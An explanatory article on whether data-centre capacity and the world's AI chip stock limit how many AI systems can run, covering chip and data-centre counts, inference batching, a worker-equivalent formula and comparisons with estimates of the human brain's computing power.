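# How far data-centre capacity limits the number of AI systems that can run

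## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Answering a question uses a small share of those chips for a few seconds, while an AI agent that works on a programming task all afternoon uses a share of them for hours. The number of chips is finite, each one needs electricity and cooling, and a large data centre takes about two years to build. Some people conclude that AI cannot soon take over much human work, because there are few data centres and billions of human brains.

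### Three versions of the claim

This argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

In the building version of the claim, the number of data centres limits the amount of AI. This would be true if each data centre did a roughly fixed amount of AI work, so that more work required more buildings. It is false if data centres differ greatly in what they hold, or if an operator can raise the output of an existing building with new chips or better software.

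The usual claim is that the computing power (compute) in existence today limits how many AI systems can run at once. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, points out that compute is finite at any given moment, however fast it grows, so some limit must exist. The open question is how high it is. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does the work of one hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already complete. About 4 million such chips existed at the end of 2024, enough to do 8 million hours of labour every hour. The world has roughly 1 billion knowledge workers, so the post puts AI's maximum contribution at the equivalent of about 1% of them. This somewhat understates the chips' output, because they run day and night while people work about eight hours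 a day. On the same assumptions, the chips do the daily work of 24 million people, or 2.4% of knowledge workers.

caseymilkweed offers this figure as a reason why AI has not had a larger economic effect. For that purpose the ceiling has to be a binding constraint, meaning that more chips would lead to more work done. If AI systems can do only some tasks, or if firms adopt them slowly, chips will stand idle and the ceiling will explain nothing, even with the arithmetic correct. Reports of a "compute crunch", which Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes as demand possibly growing faster than companies can build and power data centres, are evidence that the limit has begun to bind for some services.

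The growth version is the claim that the stock of chips cannot grow fast enough for AI to do a large share of human work. Testing it requires a date, and the result depends on how fast the stock grows and how fast the compute needed for a given piece of work falls. caseymilkweed accepts the stock version but rejects the growth version, calculating that if the cost of running models keeps falling tenfold a year, the 1% figure for 2025 becomes 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) takes a similar view, that the number of digital employees is lower than most people think but growing faster than they think. A slowdown in construction would favour the growth version, and *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect one. Its publisher, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing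 behind AI, observes that a company can rent a few chips almost at once, whereas new data centres and chip factories take years.

Economists draw a different conclusion from the same scarcity. Noahpinion argues that people may keep well-paid work even if AI surpasses them at every task, because the owners of scarce chips will reserve them for the most valuable uses. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes humans as limited by time and AI as limited by compute. Their reasoning requires only that compute stay scarce, which is possible even if the total amount is large.

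### What a data centre contains and what the units measure

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and their power supply, cooling and network links. The chips in an AI data centre sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one common Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it from metal plates on the chips to chillers outside, which release it. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators as backup.

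Data centres vary enormously in size. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023. Counting data centres gives two such sites equal weight, so the number of buildings is not a sound measure of AI capacity. Buildings still matter because they bring chips and power together, and a shortage of buildings could delay the use of new chips.

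Better measures of capacity are based on how much arithmetic the chips can do. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. An H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s at a common level of numerical precision. Because companies use many kinds of chip, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two.

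Gigawatts measure the electric power that a site or company can use. As chips improve, each gigawatt supports more computing. OpenAI's power capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, an increase of between nine and ten times. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17 times over the same period, from 103,000 to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A forecast of computing power that assumes a constant amount per gigawatt will therefore be too low.

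Companies use this capacity mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model. In its first stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or do work. Only inference supplies AI labour to customers, although some training compute goes into making future AI labour better or cheaper.

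A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Producing a token takes about two FLOP for every parameter (weight) the model uses. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so a model's total size is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Newer "reasoning" models write long intermediate steps before they answer, which raises the number of tokens per task.

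### How one server handles many requests

During inference, many conversations share a single copy of the model, so one AI worker does not correspond to one machine.

The operator first loads the weights into the memory of a server or a group of servers. The weights of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, take up 670 gigabytes, as Saxena, Ju and colleagues (2026) report in *BOOST*. Each user then adds only about 1 gigabyte for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. This memory holds the KV cache, which stores the model's internal representation of the text so far. A group of chips with 2,000 gigabytes of memory could serve only two users if each needed a separate copy of the model. With one shared copy, it has room for about 1,330 conversations of that length, ignoring some working space. *ShuntServe* (2026) uses the same calculation to choose how many requests to run together, subtracting the weights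 and the working space from total memory and dividing the remainder by the memory that one request needs.

Sharing saves time as well as memory. A model produces an answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each token. *GAUSS* (2026) explains that with a single request, most of the chips' arithmetic capacity is wasted while they wait for that read. Batching lets the chips read the weights once, apply them to every request in the batch, and produce one new token for each. With continuous batching, queued requests replace finished ones after each of these steps, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one.

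Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX, worked through the timing on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Reiner Pope*. One step takes at least as long as the slower of two processes:

arithmetic time = B × N_active ÷ F

memory time = (N_total + B × K) ÷ M

Here B is the number of requests in the batch, N_active the number of parameters used for each token, F the chips' arithmetic speed, N_total the size of the weights, K the size of one conversation's cache, and M the speed of memory. N_total does not grow with B, because all the requests in a batch share one read of the weights. Dividing the step time by B gives the chip time per token, which is very high for a single request and falls as the batch grows, until it reaches a minimum set by the arithmetic or by reading the caches. Pope estimates that serving users one at a time could cost a thousand times as much as serving them in batches.

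Ignoring the caches, the two times are equal when B is about 300 × N_total ÷ N_active, where the 300 is a ratio fixed by the hardware. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters per token, B is about 2,400 requests. Pope rounds this to 2,000, and at 64 steps a second those requests receive 128,000 tokens a second in total.

Services in use show the same pattern as this idealised calculation. In 2025, DeepSeek's service produced 14,800 tokens a second on each eight-chip server generating replies, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each reply arrived at 20 to 22 tokens a second, which implies roughly 700 replies in progress on one server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second per server with a DeepSeek model running across 12 servers. An instance, meaning one running conversation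 or agent, is thus a place in a batch, which may be spread over several machines.

The number of instances a server can run also depends on how fast each one has to go. In one set-up that SemiAnalysis tested for *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off in *Inference economics of language models* and finds the fastest arrangement at each cost per token. The number of instances that a given stock of chips can run is therefore not fixed. An instance that runs ten times as fast may also do ten times the work in an hour, so it makes more sense to measure work than to count instances.

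Batches need enough requests to fill them. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran the model Mixtral on the same H100 hardware under different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Power use changes much less than output does. In tests on newer Nvidia chips in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second as requests arrived more often, while the GPUs' power draw rose only from 662 to 802 watts. A site's capacity in gigawatts indicates how much computing it could do, but is a weak guide to how much it is doing.

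### From chips to worker-equivalents

One identity connects the chip stock to human labour:

worker-equivalents = chip stock × share operational × share used for inference × utilisation ÷ compute needed per worker

A worker-equivalent is the AI capacity needed to do as much of a given kind of task in a day as one person does in eight hours. Operational chips are those housed in a building and supplied with power, which excludes chips that have been sold but not switched on. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in real work.

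In an invented example, companies have bought 1,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. If 80% are running and half of those do inference, that leaves 400 chips for inference. At 25% utilisation, they do as much as 100 chips at full speed, or 10^17 FLOP/s, which comes to 8.64 × 10^21 FLOP over 24 hours. If an AI system needs 5 million tokens to do one person's daily work, at 200 billion FLOP per token, that work takes 10^18 FLOP. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 8,640 worker-equivalents, or more than eight for every chip bought.

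Changing the last factor can overturn the result. If the same work took 50 million tokens, the answer would be 864 worker-equivalents. If each worker needed 10^15 FLOP/s for eight hours, a figure some people take from estimates of the human brain, it would be 300, fewer than one for every three chips. The same arithmetic covers the growth version of the claim, because changes multiply. If the stock doubles while the compute per worker halves, the number of worker-equivalents quadruples.

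Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* follows the identity closely. It assigns about 44% of OpenAI's chips to inference, assumes utilisation of 5% to 30%, and allows 100 to 600 billion FLOP per GPT-5 token. Between their extremes, the utilisation and FLOP ranges alone produce a 36-fold spread, which excludes any uncertainty about how many tokens a day's work requires.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different factors:

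| Factor | Invented value | Evidence that measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 1,000 | Chip sales, company accounts, factory output |
| Share operational | 80% | Power disclosures, satellite images of sites |
| Share used for inference | 50% | AI companies' spending and reported use of chips |
| Utilisation | 25% | Server tests, operators' traffic figures |
| Compute needed per worker | 10^18 FLOP a day | Brain comparisons, token counts, timed tasks |

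Supply-chain evidence shows how quickly the first factor can grow, and efficiency trends show how the last one changes. Rationing and rising rental prices help show whether the total falls short of demand, though they don't measure any of the factors.

Utilisation is easy to misread because Patil and the identity define it differently. Patil divides output by the most that a given set-up can produce, whereas the identity compares output with the chip's theoretical peak. A server can be fully utilised by Patil's definition and still reach only a modest fraction of peak speed, because its chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that long conversations increase this waiting and that a fuller method would count memory speed directly.

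Applying one company's inference share to the whole world is misleading. Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories, where likely uses include recommendation systems, image generation, biology and robotics. A chip that ranks videos all day is doing inference, but it is not available to draft contracts or write software unless its owner stops using it for ranking.

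## Counts of buildings, chips and electric power

### How many data centres there are

Articles about AI often put the number of data centres in the world at about 12,000. *Data Centers Are Swallowing Up Our Human Resources* (2026), an opinion article in Psychiatric Times, takes this figure from the website of Cargoson, a freight-management software company, where Leichter's *Number of Data Centers by Country (November 2025)* (2025) credits Cloudscene, an online directory of data centres. Fleck (2026), a journalist at the statistics company Statista, found just over 11,700 operational sites in the same directory in May 2026, including 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 523 in the United Kingdom. Leichter had given the same national figures six months earlier, during a construction boom, so at least part of the directory was probably out of date.

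Other inventories count from about 6,000 to 13,000 sites, and the totals differ mainly because each inventory defines a data centre differently. Data Center Map's *Data Centers* lists 11,102 sites, most of them submitted by operators that sell space, cloud computing or network connections. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported on an analysis of 8,808 operational sites. ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) forecast 6,111 "public" data centres for the end of 2025, while a database from 451 Research covers more than 13,000 sites, including cryptocurrency mines. A directory of commercial providers will miss most private server rooms, even though Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* attributes 32% of the world's capacity to sites that companies run on their own premises.

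Many of the largest sites serve "hyperscalers", the big cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group counted 1,360 hyperscale data centres at the end of 2025 and estimated that they held 48% of all capacity. ABI Research forecast only 567 for the same date, so the term evidently has no fixed meaning. According to Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), the number of hyperscale sites has nearly tripled since early 2018 and their total capacity has more than quadrupled, so the average site's capacity has grown by more than a third.

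### A server hall and a gigawatt campus

The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, estimates that all data centres together use 67.7 gigawatts of electricity. That averages less than 6 megawatts each across 12,000 sites, though actual use varies widely from site to site.

A directory could list a small hall and a huge campus as one data centre each, even though their AI capacity differs greatly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and has the peak speed of 2.53 H100s. A hall with one megawatt of power for its computers could therefore run about 480 GB200s, equal to about 1,200 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana,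 has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. Its computing capacity is nearly 600 times that of the hall. A hall of ordinary office servers would also count as one data centre, but would add almost nothing to AI capacity.

Capacity can also rise with no change in the number of sites. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, when it became the largest AI data centre in the world, and its capacity has since more than doubled. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site in Papillion with 80,000 H100-equivalents.

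Fewer than 100 sites hold much of the world's AI compute. In late 2025, 13 large American data centres had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of all those delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites, which it credited with 44% of global AI compute in *AI data centers*. The increase reflects both wider coverage and new construction. Those 86 sites make up less than 1% of the usual count of data centres worldwide.

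Even dedicated AI sites differ greatly in size. In a larger sample of 99, Epoch AI found facilities from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. Huawei's flagship site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 99 facilities have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. The average draw of such sites is typically 60–80% of capacity, which would be 12 to 16 gigawatts, or around a fifth of IDCA's total for all data centres. This comparison is approximate because the two totals come from different dates.

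These differences rule out the building version of the claim, so the rest of the inventory has to start from chips.

### How Epoch AI estimates the number of chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from their accounts. Its most detailed method is for Nvidia, the largest supplier. It takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from data-centre computing products and subtracts an estimated 1–5% for software and cloud services. It then splits the rest among chip models, based on what Nvidia has told investors about its product mix. Finally, it divides each model's revenue by the model's average price, taken from press reports and analysts, to estimate the number of chips sold.

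In the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the GB200. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that revenue would equal sales of 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Counting each chip as 2.53 H100s gives roughly 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents.

Figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, both excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, slightly more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% fewer. Because each Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half H100s, the shortfall outweighs the excess, and the model may understate Nvidia's total by somewhat less than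 a million H100-equivalents.

Evidence for the other makers is weaker. Google designs its chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom's help, so Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing Broadcom's revenue from them by a price estimated from production costs. For Amazon it relies mainly on a company statement about one chip model, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Epoch AI says the top of most of its 90% ranges is about twice the bottom, and it has most confidence in its Nvidia figures and least in its Amazon figures.

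Epoch AI adds up these different chips by comparing their peak rates of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic now common in inference. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these a second, twice its speed at 16-bit precision, which was used for the earlier figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. The choice of precision usually makes little difference to the number of H100-equivalents, but anyone converting that number back into FLOP/s has to use the H100's speed at the precision used for the count.

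### Chips sold and chips running

On January 8, 2026, Epoch AI announced that the world's AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*; The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. The two figures are compatible because sales through September 2025 came to about 16 million, and companies shipped about 4.5 million more in the last three months of the year, to judge by Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia supplied almost two-thirds of that quarter's computing power and Google a little over a fifth, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplying the rest.

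In that quarter, Synergy's count of hyperscale data centres rose 5%, from 1,297 to 1,360, while the stock of AI chips sold rose by more than 25%.

Some of these chips were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, although by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the chips reach a data centre, such as when it supplies a server assembler. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operational at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they start two quarters after. The operational share in the previous section's identity was therefore between 60% and 80%. The same lag leaves a larger share of chips idle when sales are growing quickly, because more of the stock is new.

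Running every chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI multiplies the number of each chip sold by its maximum rated power, which gives about 12 gigawatts, then multiplies that by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The multiplier is uncertain. Elsewhere Epoch AI describes a data centre's total draw as roughly twice that of its chips, which would give 24 gigawatts. Actual consumption at the end of 2025 was lower than either figure, since many chips were waiting for installation and those in service did not all run at full load.

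According to Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of electricity for computers can run about 690 H100 chips, or enough GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s. Replacing H100s with GB200s would therefore raise a site's computing capacity by about three-quarters on the same electricity supply, if the building could cool the new chips.

### How fast the stock has grown

The most widely quoted growth rate is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the rate describes the chips sold in each quarter, not the accumulated stock. The rate also covers 2023, when sales jumped after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

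Epoch AI now estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the new rate, published in *Data Insights* in an update dated October 29, 2026, they double every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July. A calculation that still uses 3.3-fold growth would overstate quarterly additions by about a third after one year and by nearly three-quarters after two.

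The stock continued to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* uses a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents for March 31, 2026, about five times the 4 million H100s that caseymilkweed's calculation assumed for the end of 2024. The 2026 figure matches total sales at the end of 2025, as expected with a one-quarter lag.

Extending the 2.5-fold trend from the last quarter of 2025 suggests that roughly 42 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of September 2026, and that about 33 million of them were running if the lag was still one quarter. Google's chips offer a partial check. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025. Doubling in nine months matches the trend, but the growth was uneven, with shipments still at only about 1 million H100-equivalents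 in the second quarter. Most of the jump in the third quarter came from selling 65% more chips, and the rest came from each chip being more powerful.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. It led because of its own TPUs, which made up three-quarters of its fleet. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

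These shares are less certain than the total. Nvidia discloses only that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI also doesn't account for chips smuggled into China, so its figures for Chinese ownership may be too low, though smuggling doesn't change the total number Nvidia sold.

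Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta spread their own chips across many businesses. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover all the chips that five leading laboratories used for research, training and inference:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main evidence |
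|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own statement of power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and an estimated share of it |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo giving its power capacity as 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and an estimated share of it |
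| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

OpenAI's figure has the best support. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts includes power for cooling. Epoch AI thinks it probably covers only the computers, but if it includes cooling, OpenAI had fewer chips than the table shows.

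Anthropic's figure depends on a rival's memo to investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing over the year. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference between the two ratios. For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplied Google's 5 million H100-equivalents by the share it believes were running (69%) and the share it assigns to DeepMind (46%). Epoch AI calls several of its inputs guesswork, so the order of the top two in the table could easily be wrong.

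The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the operational stock if 16 million were running, or about half if only 12 million were. Much of the rest did other kinds of work. Meta's recommendation systems alone may have used around half of the company's AI chips in 2025.

A laboratory can therefore expand faster than the world stock by taking over chips that already exist. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. The deal gave Anthropic more capacity to run its models but added nothing to the world total. One company can thus be short of chips while there are many elsewhere, at least until the leading laboratories have taken over most of them.

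### Computing outside data centres

AI can also run outside large data centres. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A hospital or bank may do this on a few servers in its own building to keep its data private. Synergy found that company-owned sites are growing again because of generative AI, after a long period of almost no growth. Most of this capacity is already included in the chip total of 20 million, because Epoch AI counts AI chips by sales, wherever the buyer installs them.

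Epoch AI does not count Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars or its gaming GPUs, although some people use the gaming GPUs for AI. Data-centre products have brought in more than 80% of Nvidia's revenue since 2024. Revenue understates the arithmetic capacity of gaming cards because they cost much less than data-centre chips for the same peak speed. The world's gaming cards, laptops and phones could have a substantial combined peak speed in theory.

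Much of the computing power in personal devices can't be used to run large AI models. DeepSeek R1's 670 gigabytes of weights would fill 28 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and home networks are far too slow to join cards in different houses into one efficient machine. Smaller models do fit on a single card or a good laptop, and some fit on a phone. They can summarise a document or suggest a reply, but are generally weaker at long and difficult tasks. A personal device also tends to serve one user at a time, so it loses most of the benefit of batching, and it sits idle for much of the day.

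Local devices may therefore run a great many short conversations with small models but add little to the supply of AI systems that could do a skilled person's job. This is a judgement based on memory sizes and the economics of batching, not a measurement. It would change if much smaller models could do such work well enough, because people already own the devices and no new data centre would be needed.

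### What the inventories leave out

Several omissions from the chip count are probably small. Epoch AI has no data on Groq, Cerebras or Intel, but believes including them would not meaningfully change its power estimate. Meta's own chips are missing too, but there were few of them in 2025. The records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most other makers, so the count excludes older hardware.

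Epoch AI never subtracts retired chips, which pushes the error the other way and makes its count too high. The effect is limited because most of the stock is new. The total computing power sold tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Even if owners had scrapped every chip from before 2025, more than 13 million H100-equivalents would have remained.

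Measuring chips by peak speed is a more serious weakness, because inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has essentially the same peak speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100-equivalent, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, which is too little to load DeepSeek R1. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 458 after loading the model, enough for about 450 conversations of 32,000 tokens if working space is ignored. The two servers therefore have the same score in the inventory, although one can run several hundred instances of this model and the other can run none.

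*Our latest work* describes the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 and which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Combining the index with its sales data, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured by peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold. A forecast of that year's growth in agent capacity based on H100-equivalents alone would have been more than 40% too low.

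## Estimates that compare the chip stock with human brains

Converting a number of chips into a number of AI workers requires a figure for the computing power each worker needs. The human brain is a natural reference point because it is the only system known to do every human job. Some estimates therefore divide the total computing power of a stock of chips by that of one brain, and the result at first seems to support the view that AI is too scarce to replace much human labour.

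### How Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power

The figure for the brain usually comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, even if it worked differently from a brain. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it, all within an hour.

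The method he trusts most counts the signals that neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send one another. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to its synapses and affects whether the neurons on the other side fire. Carlsmith estimates that an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which is slower than many earlier authors assumed. The calculation then has two steps:

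10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reaching synapses each second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough for simple models of how a spike affects the next neuron, and the higher figure allows for complications. Working out when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Across the whole brain, that gives the same range as the estimate for spikes.

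Learning, which changes the strength of synapses, is one of the largest uncertainties. A classic rule that adjusts each synapse according to the activity on either side of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The estimate would be higher if a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived. At one FLOP per update, that alone would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

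Another approach is to take software that can already do the job of one part of the brain, and scale up its computing needs to the whole brain. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies a picture with about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. He then assumes that fully matching human performance takes 100 times as much, and that the brain devotes 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity to the task, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these assumptions "very made-up", and the others he tries give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

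Estimates based on the retina, the nerve tissue that first processes what the eye sees, vary more widely. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that it does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's actual signals gives 10^16 to 10^20, but those networks may do far more arithmetic than the job needs.

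A looser limit comes from physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain's 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does a FLOP, so on 20 watts it could not do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP a second. The brain may not compute this way, so the limit might not apply to it, but several of the experts were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP a second than this.

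Carlsmith also mentions two estimates based on how fast information moves around the brain, but he didn't check either. AI Impacts, a research group, took the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight supercomputers, applied it to the brain and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's communication was no better than that of a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

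Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 comes from counting signals, and he attaches no probability to it. He warns that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures and that neuroscience is far from settling the matter. Scientists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

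### Dividing the chip stock by the brain

In Epoch AI's main scenario, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second each, they could do 3.2 × 10^22 operations a second in total. Dividing by 10^15 operations a second per brain gives 32 million brains, equal to 0.4% of the world's population of 8 billion.

The table repeats the division for both ends of the signal-counting range and allows for the 5% to 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's chips.

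| FLOP/s per brain | Brains at full utilisation | Share of 8 billion people | Brains at 30% utilisation | Brains at 5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.2 billion | 40% | 960 million | 160 million |
| 10^15 | 32 million | 0.4% | 9.6 million | 1.6 million |
| 10^17 | 320,000 | 0.004% | 96,000 | 16,000 |

Even these numbers are generous, because they assume that no chip trains new models or ranks videos.

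The comparison with human brains gives the strongest form of the claim that chips limit AI. On the central estimate and at 30% utilisation, the chips could run the equivalent of one human brain for every 830 people. Even the about 33 million H100-equivalents running by September 2026 would amount to fewer than 20 million brains.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power the brain is assumed to have. At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, the chips of 2025 could run 960 million brains at 30% utilisation, almost as many as there are knowledge workers in the world. At 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, they could run 32 at full utilisation.

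Carlsmith's figures also do not logically establish a ceiling on how many systems the chips could run. He compares his method to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when only one bridge exists to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the chips could run *at least* 32 million human-level systems at full utilisation, given the right software. Treating that number as a ceiling requires evidence that they could not run many more.

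### Why a job may need less than a brain

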